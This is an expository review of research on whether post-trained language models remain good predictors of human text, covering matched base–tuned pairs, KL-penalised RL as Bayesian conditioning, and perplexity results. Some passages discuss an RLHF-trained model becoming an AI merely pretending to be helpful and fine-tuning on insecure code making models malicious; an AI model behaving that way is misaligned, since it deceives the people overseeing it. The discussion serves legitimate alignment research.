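# Measuring how conditionable a post-trained language model remains

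## What it means for a tuned model to remain a predictor

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, developers run trillions of tokens of mostly human writing through the network and adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is a base model. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, then turns these predictors of arbitrary documents into assistants that answer requests.

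A tuned assistant is far easier to use than a base model, but it may be a worse predictor. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes world modelling, which is predicting what comes next in any document, from agent modelling, which is acting towards a user's goals. The tuned models tested in the paper had lost some of their skill at world modelling. Those models are now old and training methods have changed, so we need new measurements to know how much of that skill a given model retains.

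### A prompt as evidence about its source

Suppose the prompt is the opening of a letter: "Boston, March 14th, 1894. My dear Sister, Yours of the 2nd inst. reached me only this morning, the roads being". It contains no instruction. A good predictor puts most of its probability on words that a correspondent of the time might have written next, such as "nearly impassable" or "still deep in snow", and almost none on "closed for resurfacing". Further on, it leaves open whether the letter turns to a cousin's illness or the price of coal, because real letters of this sort went many ways. The prediction is a whole distribution over continuations:

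$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the continuation. Repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text gives one sample from this distribution.

The date and the greeting matter because they are evidence about who wrote the text. An ideal predictor would weigh the possible sources $s$ by how well each fits the prompt:

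$$P(y \mid x)=\sum_{s}P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,s)$$

The letter might have been written by a Bostonian of 1894, a novelist of the same decade, or a living author of historical fiction. The correct prediction is a sum over these sources, weighted by how likely each one is, though the network need not compute this sum explicitly. If a 2019 copyright notice appeared above the letter, the living author should get more weight, and modern phrasing should become more likely.

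*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this view at length. It compares a model's training data to camera footage, in that the world produces text, and web scraping and filtering record some of it. On this account, the model infers which states of the world most likely produced the prompt, then predicts the next words from those states. A prompt is therefore only an observation from which the model infers facts about the world. The letter's heading shows that the document bears the date 1894, but the model must still infer whether anyone wrote it that year, because it could always be fiction or parody.

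### The stages of post-training

Most assistants go through some combination of four kinds of training.

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example dialogues in which an assistant responds well.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** takes a longer route. People rank several outputs, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly.
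- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

Tuning made models much more useful from the start. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the company's human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But of the four methods, only SFT keeps the pretraining objective of matching a body of text, and that text is narrow. The others reward good answers, however rare such answers are in real documents.

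### Conditionability, responsiveness and fidelity

Conditionability is how much, and how accurately, a model's output distribution still changes when the prompt describes or shows a different source of text. Let $P_c$ be the real distribution of text from source $c$, and $Q_c$ the model's distribution when the prompt indicates that source. Responsiveness is the distance between $Q_c$ and $Q_{c'}$ for two different sources $c$ and $c'$, and fidelity is how close $Q_c$ is to $P_c$.

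A model can be responsive, changing its output for each source it is asked to imitate, without matching any of them. An unresponsive model can look faithful only if the test is too narrow. For example, a model that always writes like a 1990s journalist will look faithful if it is tested only on 1990s journalism. To match two sources that really differ, a model has to change its output. A good test therefore needs several sources, with real text or real frequencies from each.

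An experiment on base rates shows that a model can be more responsive without being more faithful. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI, with a prompt that stated how common AI texts were. If the stated share of AI texts rises from one half to three quarters, the prior odds go from 1 to 3, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds of the answer "AI" should rise by the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, for every text. The base models shifted by less than Bayes' rule required, and most of the tuned models shifted by more. The tuned models were more responsive, but overshooting is as much a failure of fidelity as undershooting.

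*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from English texts of 1831 to 1930. When the researchers asked GPT-6 for something from 1884, a classifier trained to date prose usually placed the result within four years of the target. But when they read the output themselves, they found characters saying "thee" and "thou" where no novelist of the time would have had them do so, and some of the women were exaggeratedly pious. The model had shifted its style substantially towards 1884, but the result was a caricature of the period's prose.

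### Predicting, obeying and varying

Predicting a source, obeying an instruction to imitate it, and producing varied output are easy to confuse, but a model can do any one of them without the other two.

A model can predict text well when there is no instruction to follow and almost no variation in what comes next. Many formal letters of the 1890s closed with "I remain, Sir, your obedient", and after those words a good base model gives nearly all its probability to "servant". A prediction can also conflict with an instruction. OpenAI published an example in which GPT-3, which had no assistant training, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model continued with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a sensible guess about the document, since a line like that on its own often belongs to a list of exercises. Fortune (2022)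 reported the same behaviour as an alignment problem in OpenAI's only commercial product, which is also fair, because paying customers wanted an explanation.

A tuned model can obey a request while failing at both prediction and variety. For example, West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that tuned models favour 7 when asked for a random number. Any single 7 satisfies the request, so the bias shows only over many repetitions, where a fair random process would produce 7 about as often as any other number in the range.

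Raising the sampling temperature is enough to make a model's output more varied. The temperature $T$ replaces each token probability $p$ with a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so at $T=1$ the model samples from its own distribution. As $T$ grows, all tokens in the vocabulary approach equal probability, and the output becomes extremely varied but meaningless. Variety without validity also occurs, less severely, in ordinary use. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gave base models a task description with no examples. The valid outputs were diverse, but fewer than a fifth of all outputs were valid.

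A high score for following instructions or for diversity is weak evidence that a model can still predict text from a given source. An assistant that convincingly imitates a Victorian writer on request may poorly estimate the probability of a sentence that a real Victorian wrote.

### Who needs a conditionable model

Hubinger and colleagues make the safety case for keeping a model a predictor. They propose getting useful work out of a powerful model by choosing what it predicts. The user writes a prompt that looks most likely to have come from a trustworthy source, such as human researchers working on a hard problem without AI help, and the model predicts how the text continues. They advise against prompts that call for the output of an AI system, since a faithful prediction of an unsafe system would be unsafe too. They also argue that prediction is a simpler goal than satisfying human preferences,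 so training is less likely to produce a system that only pretends to pursue it.

They tried a small version on a tuned GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the title was preceded by "ARC Technical Report", which names a research organisation in the field, the model wrote a document that claimed to be a full solution. The added words changed the output, but the document contained no solution, and perhaps they only made a claim to have one more likely. The authors see a more serious difficulty with prompts that imply a brilliant result. Today's researchers are unlikely to produce one, so such a prompt raises the probability of odd explanations, including an AI author.

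Conditioning a tuned model on a chosen source accomplishes nothing if the model writes in one assistant's voice whatever the prompt contains. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after RLHF, with the tuning acting as one more condition on its predictions. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described a compatible view, in which pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

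Social scientists who simulate survey respondents need a tuned model to remain a predictor because they want to measure the spread of opinion in a population. If the public divides 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always gives the majority answer will match most individuals, but its simulated population will be unanimous.

Historians want to use language models to simulate period writers they can question. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, point out that although nobody can rerun history, a researcher could train models with and without the "New Woman" novels of the late nineteenth century and compare the text they generate about marriage. *Chronologic* suggests taking advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how its probability changes as the prompt varies the date, country or genre. That experiment requires accurate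 probabilities, not just one plausible answer in period style. Concern about losing those probabilities already affects how people build historical models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes keeping instruction tuning light to limit drift away from the language of the period.

Writers who want variety have the simplest need. An author who asks for twenty openings to a story gains little if they are all the same opening in different words. West and Potts found that tuned models favour pleasant writing over originality.

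### Why the basic comparison is a matched pair

A low score on any test of conditionability has at least two possible explanations. Post-training may have damaged the ability, or the model may never have had it. In 2025, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o a passage from a book published between 1905 and 1914, stated the date and asked for a continuation in the same style. Their dating classifier mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century. GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, produced text that fit the period. This comparison doesn't establish that assistant training caused GPT-4o's failure, because the two models also differ in size and in nearly all their training data. GPT-4o's base model might also have produced modern-sounding text, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test it.

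A matched pair, meaning a base model and a post-trained model made from it, removes most of this ambiguity. Both models share the same pretraining, so when they are run on the same items, the difference in scores comes from post-training. The prompt format still needs care, because tuned models are built for a chat layout and base models for plain text. Sorensen and colleagues, who used pairs from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, tried each tuned model with the plain format and two chat formats and reported the best result. Otherwise, a low score caused by an unfamiliar format could be mistaken for a lost ability.

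Some developers also release the intermediate versions, which lets researchers attribute a change to one stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such chains for models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them from the Allen Institute for AI, whose Olmo 3 family is the most complete. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints descended from one base, including six that went from the base to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. Even in this family, the SFT version of the ordinary chat model starts from the SFT version of the reasoning model, so its distance from the base reflects two rounds of SFT.

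The base model itself may no longer be a pure predictor. Many developers now add midtraining, a phase on more specialised data between pretraining and post-training, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that this data often includes text in instruction format. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) state in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A small gap between a base model and its tuned version could therefore mean that post-training did little harm, or that some of the change had already happened in the base model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) prefers OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base because newer base models may have been trained on the output of other language models.

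Researchers usually cannot compare a closed model with its base, because the company does not release the base. Some open models also lack a public base; Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B is one. OpenAI retired its older text-completion models in January 2024 and had no plans at the time to release new ones through that interface. Many tests also require probabilities, which are hard to obtain in any meaningful form from closed models and from models that write out long reasoning before they answer, so *Chronologic* scores these models on freely written text. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both used in the historical tests, for shutdown on 14 January 2027, after which outside researchers will have no ordinary way to repeat the results.

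## Three ways tuning can change a predictor

Suppose a base model continues the Boston letter of 1894 convincingly and its tuned version does not. Tuning could have reweighted the base model's predictions, suppressed them or destroyed them. A longer prompt may be enough to recover reweighted predictions, but suppressed ones need to be read out another way, and destroyed ones need new training.

On the reweighting hypothesis, the tuned model still predicts documents from many sources, but it starts with different probabilities for who is writing. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical model trained on text from three people: rude Larry, polite Bob and helpful Alice. Fine-tuning on helpful answers makes Larry's kind of text less likely, but the model can still predict it. If that is right, a prompt with enough of Larry's writing in it should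 make the model continue in his style.

Under the suppression hypothesis, the network still holds the base model's predictions but no longer expresses them in its ordinary output. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with those of groups of people in 20 datasets. Tuned models were consistently closer to the human distribution when they wrote out a percentage for each option than when the researchers read the probabilities of the answer tokens. The network therefore held at least some information about the human distribution that the token probabilities didn't reflect. But the written percentages may come from another source, such as remembered survey reports, so they don't prove that the base model's predictions survived.

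On the loss hypothesis, the predictions are gone and the model follows some other policy, or rule for choosing its output, such as writing whatever scored well in training. The forum post argues that strong reinforcement learning has this effect. Its evidence is that the reasoning that models write before answering can become less readable to humans, which is odd if training only selects among human-like writers. This is a fair point about reasoning text, but it is weak evidence about whether the same model could still predict a letter.

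A simpler possibility is that tuning might only make the output more deterministic, which would be a mild form of suppression. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and it describes a check for this explanation. If tuning had only sharpened the distribution, the most probable answer would stay the same, so accuracy would hold steady or rise even while log-loss got worse. A fall in accuracy would mean that tuning had changed the most probable answer.

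### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues call their version of the reweighting idea the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. It holds that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements one particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, say, an agent that pursues high reward. A conditional here is the pretrained distribution given some added observation. RLHF would build that observation into the model instead of stating it in the text as a prompt does, and the observation might be something like "a human rater approved of this text".

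Their doubts about the hypothesis come in two versions, because nobody knows how much the result of training depends on the path it takes. In the version where the path matters a lot, training starts from a base model that must contain some machinery for predicting people who pursue goals. RLHF might first select the prediction of a very helpful agent. Further training could then remove everything except that agent's goal-seeking core, which would now choose the output directly.

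Training might instead tend towards the simplest model that earns the reward, almost regardless of the route it takes. A prompted model gets its condition from the text, but an RLHF model has to store the condition in its weights. A full description of the right sort of helpful agent could be longer than a description of an agent that has some simple goal and works out for itself what the raters want. Hubinger and colleagues think their hypothesis is much more likely to hold if the route does matter, because then starting from a predictor affects the result. They also suggest mixing pretraining data into RLHF, or penalising distance from the original model, so that the model has to stay capable of general prediction.

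Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward does not determine which conditional the model learns. Training for helpfulness could produce "this is a very helpful AI", "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "the following text is helpful", and all three could score equally well. On the Boston letter, a model that learned the third could still write as a Bostonian, though an unusually helpful one, whereas the other two conditionals make the author an AI.

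*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a stricter form of the idea, "fine-tuning = conditioning". In this view, training a model to answer input $x$ with $y$ gives more weight to hypotheses about the author that predicted $y$ and less to the others, roughly as in a Bayesian update. Some behaviour fits this well. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a string in a programming notebook, much as a base model might.

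Other behaviour does not fit this account well. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and ended the message just before the result. In one version, heads led to a task the model prefers and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, which swapped the tasks and the sides of the coin, the tuned model put substantially more probability on the outcome it preferred, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

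This is a bad prediction of a coin. It is weaker evidence against reweighting, because tuning might have raised the weight of stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues offer that explanation among others and conclude only that a tuned model is not purely a predictor. They also cite similar evidence from research on the networks' internals, which found that a small share of the features in tuned models, under 1% in one study, had no counterpart in the base model.

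### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) adds a mathematical argument for reweighting. It starts with training that maximises reward alone. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it in any proportion among texts that tie for the highest score. This would happen even with a perfect reward, because nothing in the objective favours variety.

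RLHF therefore commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value. Let $x$ stand for the model's whole answer to one fixed prompt, $p_0$ for the original model, $r(x)$ for the reward and $b$ for the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

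$$J(q)=\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)-b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

Both terms are averages over $q$, so they fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(q)=-b\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$, gives

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b},\qquad J(q)=b\log Z-b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).$$

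Since $b\log Z$ is a constant and the divergence is never negative, $J$ has exactly one maximum, at $q=p^*$. The ideal tuned model is the original model with each text's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/b}$ and then rescaled.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/b}$ as the evidence. With $b=1$ and a reward equal to the log-probability that a text has some property, the optimum is exactly the original model conditioned on that property. Hubinger and colleagues recommend building rewards this way so that developers can better predict which conditional they will get.

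In RLVR, the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $b$ shrinks towards zero, $p^*$ approaches the original model conditioned on validity. In the paper's example, a model gives five outputs probabilities of 10, 22, 18, 25 and 25%, and only the first three are valid. In the limit, those three have probabilities of 20, 44 and 36%. The valid outputs keep their old proportions, so a model that reached this target would lose only its invalid answers.

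Graded rewards can change the predictor much more, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out. The ratio of two texts' probabilities changes by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/b}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. At $b=0.001$, a low setting, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. The target is then so concentrated that even a model that matches it perfectly can give nearly the same answer every time. Texts with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so if the base model already favours one answer among them, the optimum does too.

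The theorem also covers less of real training than it may seem to. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original model in the penalty is typically the SFT version. The penalty therefore does nothing to protect predictions that SFT has already damaged, and some recent methods drop it. Training also applies the objective only to the prompts in its dataset. If these are all user requests, what the model does with an unfinished letter depends on how training generalises, which the formula does not cover.

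### Why training can miss the optimum

The derivation turned reward maximisation into minimising the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, with the model first and the target second. Pretraining and SFT minimise the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the distribution of the training text. The two directions have the same optimum if the model can match its target exactly, but different optima if it can't.

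The forward direction averages over the target, so it heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something the target often produces. This favours a model that covers everything the target produces, even if it also gives some probability to nonsense between the target's peaks. Researchers call this mass-covering. The reverse direction averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalises outputs that are improbable under the target but barely penalises the model for never producing some good ones. This is called mode-seeking, because the model can concentrate on one peak of the target and leave out the rest.

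*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. If the peaks are at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, forward KL gives a wide curve with variance 10, centred on 0, where the target has almost no probability. Reverse KL has two local solutions, each near one of the peaks.

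Hubinger and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain why RLHF models lose variety even though they would keep it at the theoretical optimum. But mode-seeking training does not always cause more forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a model with one mode for its old knowledge and another for a new task. SFT can pull probability away from the old mode to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning can move the new mode into place without changing the old one. A model might therefore give monotonous answers to requests and still predict unrelated text well.

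Dymetman distinguishes two reasons a trained model may not match $p^*$. The network may be unable to represent $p^*$, and even if it can, gradient descent may not find it. He demonstrates the first with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its last token equals its first. His model generates each token based only on the one before, so it cannot use the first token when generating the last.

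The model can still earn reward by repeating itself. At $b=0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $b=0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. The ideal target gives about 49% to the six valid sequences outside those three. The best model under the same restriction would have been roughly half as far from the target, so the restriction alone does not explain the collapse. When Dymetman lifted the restriction so the model could represent the target exactly, it still collapsed under gradient descent at small values of $b$.

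A model also cannot learn from answers it never samples. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B initially produced it about 3.5% of the time and learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. With $b=0.1$, the formula would raise a text's probability from 0.5% to 99%, so finite training can fall far short of the optimum. Clay and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning with partial credit for near misses could teach behaviour to which the base model gave negligible probability.

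### Two writers: an illustration

Here is an invented example of how reweighting would look in a test. The base model gives two writers equal probability. Tuning makes the first writer 99 times as likely as the second. The prompt then shows sentences by the second writer, each three times as likely under that writer as under the first.

By Bayes' rule, each sentence triples the odds on the disfavoured writer, so five sentences multiply them by $3^5=243$. The base model starts at 1 to 1 and ends at 243 to 1, or 99.6%. The reweighted model starts at 1 to 99 and ends at 243 to 99, or 71%. The table shows the probability each model assigns to the disfavoured writer, and includes a third model whose probability doesn't change with the evidence.

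| Sentences in the prompt | Base model | Reweighted model | Model that ignores the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 75% | 2.9% | 1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 21.4% | 1% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 71.1% | 1% |
| 8 | 99.98% | 98.5% | 1% |

With no context, the reweighted model and the one that ignores evidence are identical, and both score far worse than the base model. After one sentence of context, the two are still hard to tell apart, but after eight, the reweighted model scores almost as well as the base model. So a worse score without context does not by itself show that a model has lost its conditionability.

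In log-odds, each sentence adds $\log 3$, about 1.1, in both the base and the reweighted model. Tuning has only lowered the starting point by $\log 99$, about 4.6, which takes a little over four sentences to make up. Tests that supply examples from a source can measure how much each example adds, separately from where the model began. If examples have no effect, tuning may have suppressed the model's predictions or removed them. Telling these apart requires a different readout, or a little retraining on human text to see how quickly the predictions return.

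Reweighting also limits how much worse log-loss can get. Tuning has cut the disfavoured writer's prior probability from 50% to 1%, a factor of 50, so the reweighted model gives any document at least a fiftieth of the probability that the base model gives it. The total extra log-loss is therefore at most $\log 50$, about 3.9, however long the document is. That could raise perplexity by up to 22% on a 20-token snippet, but by at most 0.4% over 1,000 tokens. If a tuned model's extra loss keeps growing steadily through a long document, reweighting cannot explain it.

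### Rewards on texts and imperfect updating

The illustration assumes that the reward depends on who the writer is. In practice, raters and automatic checks score the answer. Suppose the disfavoured writer is blunt in three sentences out of four and the favoured writer in one out of four, so each blunt sentence is still 3-to-1 evidence for the disfavoured writer. Suppose also that the reward multiplies the weight of a polite sentence by 99, whoever wrote it. Even when the prompt leaves no doubt that the disfavoured writer is writing, the tuned model's next sentence is blunt only 2.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the base model.

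No amount of further evidence would change that, even though the model is at the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. It has reweighted texts instead of writers. If the same preference applies to every sentence, the extra log-loss on the blunt writer's real prose grows by about 2 with each sentence.

Reweighting of texts is also too flexible to test as a hypothesis unless the reward is restricted, because the right reward can make $p^*$ any distribution that covers the same texts as $p_0$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with a two-peaked target, where a suitable reward makes the optimum recover the whole mixture exactly. The claim that tuning "only reweights" is testable only if the weights belong to sources and stay fixed across prompts.

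There is evidence that training shifts weight between writers. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was fine-tuned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Training on bird names would lead to that answer only if it changed the model's estimate of when its author lived. Likewise, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, but not if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. The code is much the same in both cases, and only its implications about the author differ.

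Other behaviour looks like the result of a penalty on the text itself. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, outside any chat format. A predictor would have continued the instructions, but the model changed the subject every time. A model can therefore respond to evidence about the author on most topics but not on a few, so a test result on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

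The illustration also assumes exact Bayesian updating, but most of the models in Laubrock's base-rate experiment did not update that way. Sentences in a real document also carry overlapping information, so five formal sentences in a row are weaker evidence about a writer than five independent clues. If each sentence carried only half its nominal weight in log-odds, the base model would reach 94% after five sentences and the reweighted model only 14%. A test that stopped there could easily make the reweighted model look unresponsive to its prompt. A fair test compares the tuned model's rate of updating with that of its matched base model at several prompt lengths, including some long enough to overcome a strong prior.

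## Perplexity on human text

The most direct test of a predictor uses text that somebody has already written. The model reads the text one token at a time, and the researcher records how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of $n$ tokens, log-loss is the average negative log of those probabilities, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log Q(y_i \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

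Lower values are better for both. A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well as if it had narrowed each choice down to ten equally likely tokens. Perplexities are not strictly comparable across model families, because each family splits text into tokens differently, but the two members of a matched pair normally share one vocabulary.

Over many texts $y$ from a source $P$, the expected log-loss per text splits into two parts:

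$$\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{1}{Q(y)}=\underbrace{\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{1}{P(y)}}_{\text{entropy of the source}}+\underbrace{\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

A model's expected log-loss on human text is the entropy of the source plus the forward KL divergence between the source and the model. The entropy is the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor cannot remove. Nobody knows the entropy of Reddit comments or short stories, so a single perplexity figure cannot show how far a model is from its source. When a matched pair of base and tuned models is scored on the same texts, the entropy cancels, and the difference in log-loss estimates how much further tuning has moved the model from the source.

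Suppose that a base model and its tuned version give these probabilities to the four tokens that a person actually wrote:

| Actual token | Base model | Tuned model | Change in log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.05 | +1.61 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.59 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.01 | +2.30 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| **Perplexity** | **3.8** | **7.8** | |

The tuned model gives two of the four tokens a higher probability than the base model does, but its perplexity is twice as high because log-loss heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Raising the probability of a correct token from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59 nats, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the loss by 2.30 nats.

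### Llama 2, OLMo and the retraining test

Li and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on Llama 2 and two tuned versions of it, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and on the first OLMo and its tuned version. The nine corpora included Wikipedia, general web text, news stories and scientific papers published after the models were built, instruction data, and three sets of assistant conversations. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine. Surprisingly, this included the conversations, so the tuned models had not simply become better at predicting chat and worse at predicting documents.

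They then trained both models in each pair further on text from the target corpus. The tuned models still predicted the text less well than the base models, although a little retraining might have restored the base model's predictions if tuning had only hidden them. Li and colleagues conclude only that recovery is not trivial. Longer training might have closed the gap, and they lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

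A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to write the user's side of a conversation, using about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Some runs started from the base model and others from the tuned one. On conversations from a different dataset, the models that started from the base had lower perplexity at both sizes. The tuned models' disadvantage persisted after roughly a million training examples, which is hard to explain if tuning only lightly suppresses predictions that remain intact. The tuned network may still just have been a worse starting point for this kind of training.

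### Why acting might require self-predictability

Li and colleagues also found that when the tuned Llama 2 continued its own text, it gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base model. On human text this extreme confidence disappeared, and the tuned model gave non-negligible probability (more than $10^{-8}$) to slightly more tokens than the base model did.

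The tuned models also reused whole phrases. Across 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of the answers on average, even though Li and colleagues had adjusted the sampling to give both models similar overall variety. They call these repeated phrases anchor spans and think the spans work as an outline.

Li and colleagues explain this in terms of planning. A model that writes a long answer samples every token from its own distribution, so it has to plan around its own future output. If almost anything could come next, it cannot use the current sentence to prepare for a later one. Steering towards a few familiar phrases makes the rest of the answer predictable enough to plan for. A predictor of human documents must instead keep all the uncertainty that real documents have. They argue that a network of fixed capacity must therefore give up some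 ability at one task to do better at the other.

The last step of the argument is weak. A model needs to be predictable when it writes as the assistant, but not when it scores a letter from 1894. The planning argument doesn't rule out a network that is predictable only as the assistant, provided it can distinguish the two situations, and the tuned Llama 2's lower confidence on human text suggests that it could to some extent. If limited capacity forces the trade-off, larger models should also lose less on human text, which can be roughly checked with newer pairs of base and tuned models.

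### Newer matched pairs

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports the perplexity of six pairs of base and tuned models on what people wrote next in five sets of conversations. Tuning made perplexity worse in all thirty comparisons. The table shows four pairs on three of the sets: Reddit threads, WildChat (messages from real users to a chatbot) and MultiWOZ (people arranging restaurant and other bookings with another person). Each cell gives the base model's perplexity, then the tuned model's.

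| Pair | Reddit | WildChat | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 4.3 → 5.3 | 5.5 → 10.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 3.6 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 3.8 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 20.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 3.8 → 6.4 | 5.0 → 72.2 |

The base models have similar log-losses on every corpus, but the tuned models' losses vary more. On Reddit, tuning added about 0.2 to the log-loss of Mistral Small and about 1.9 to that of Qwen3 14B. Evidently, a model can be tuned into an assistant without a large increase in log-loss.

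Kang and colleagues also compare each model's perplexity on human replies with its perplexity on its own samples. The two should be close if the model has captured the distribution of human replies. The tuned Qwen3 14B had a perplexity of 3.3 on its own Reddit comments and 86.0 on human ones. Its base model's perplexities were much closer, at 21.2 on its own comments and 13.3 on human ones. Similar perplexities would be only weak evidence that a model has captured the human distribution, since two different distributions can have the same entropy, but a 26-fold difference is evidence that it has not.

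Results on fiction are milder. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) uses stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops to compare each model's log-loss on the author's next sentence with its log-loss on its own continuation of the same length. For the base models, log-loss on the human sentence was a little over twice that on their own. Tuning raised the ratio on the *New Yorker* stories from 2.15 to 2.99 for OLMo 3 32B and from 2.21 to 3.90 for Gemma 3 4B, but left it almost unchanged for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small.

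A ratio can grow because human text has become harder to predict or because the model's own text has become easier. Sui also reports the median differences between the two losses, and combining these with the ratios gives a rough estimate of each loss, since medians do not combine exactly. For OLMo 3 32B, log-loss rose from about 2.3 to about 2.6 on human sentences and fell from about 1.1 to 0.9 on the model's own, so about two thirds of the ratio's growth came from the model's own text. For Mistral Small, log-loss on human sentences stayed at about 2.2.

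Sui's software returned exact probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Sui gave any other token a stand-in value, usually higher than its true probability, so the figures understate the loss on surprising tokens, where an overconfident model does worst.

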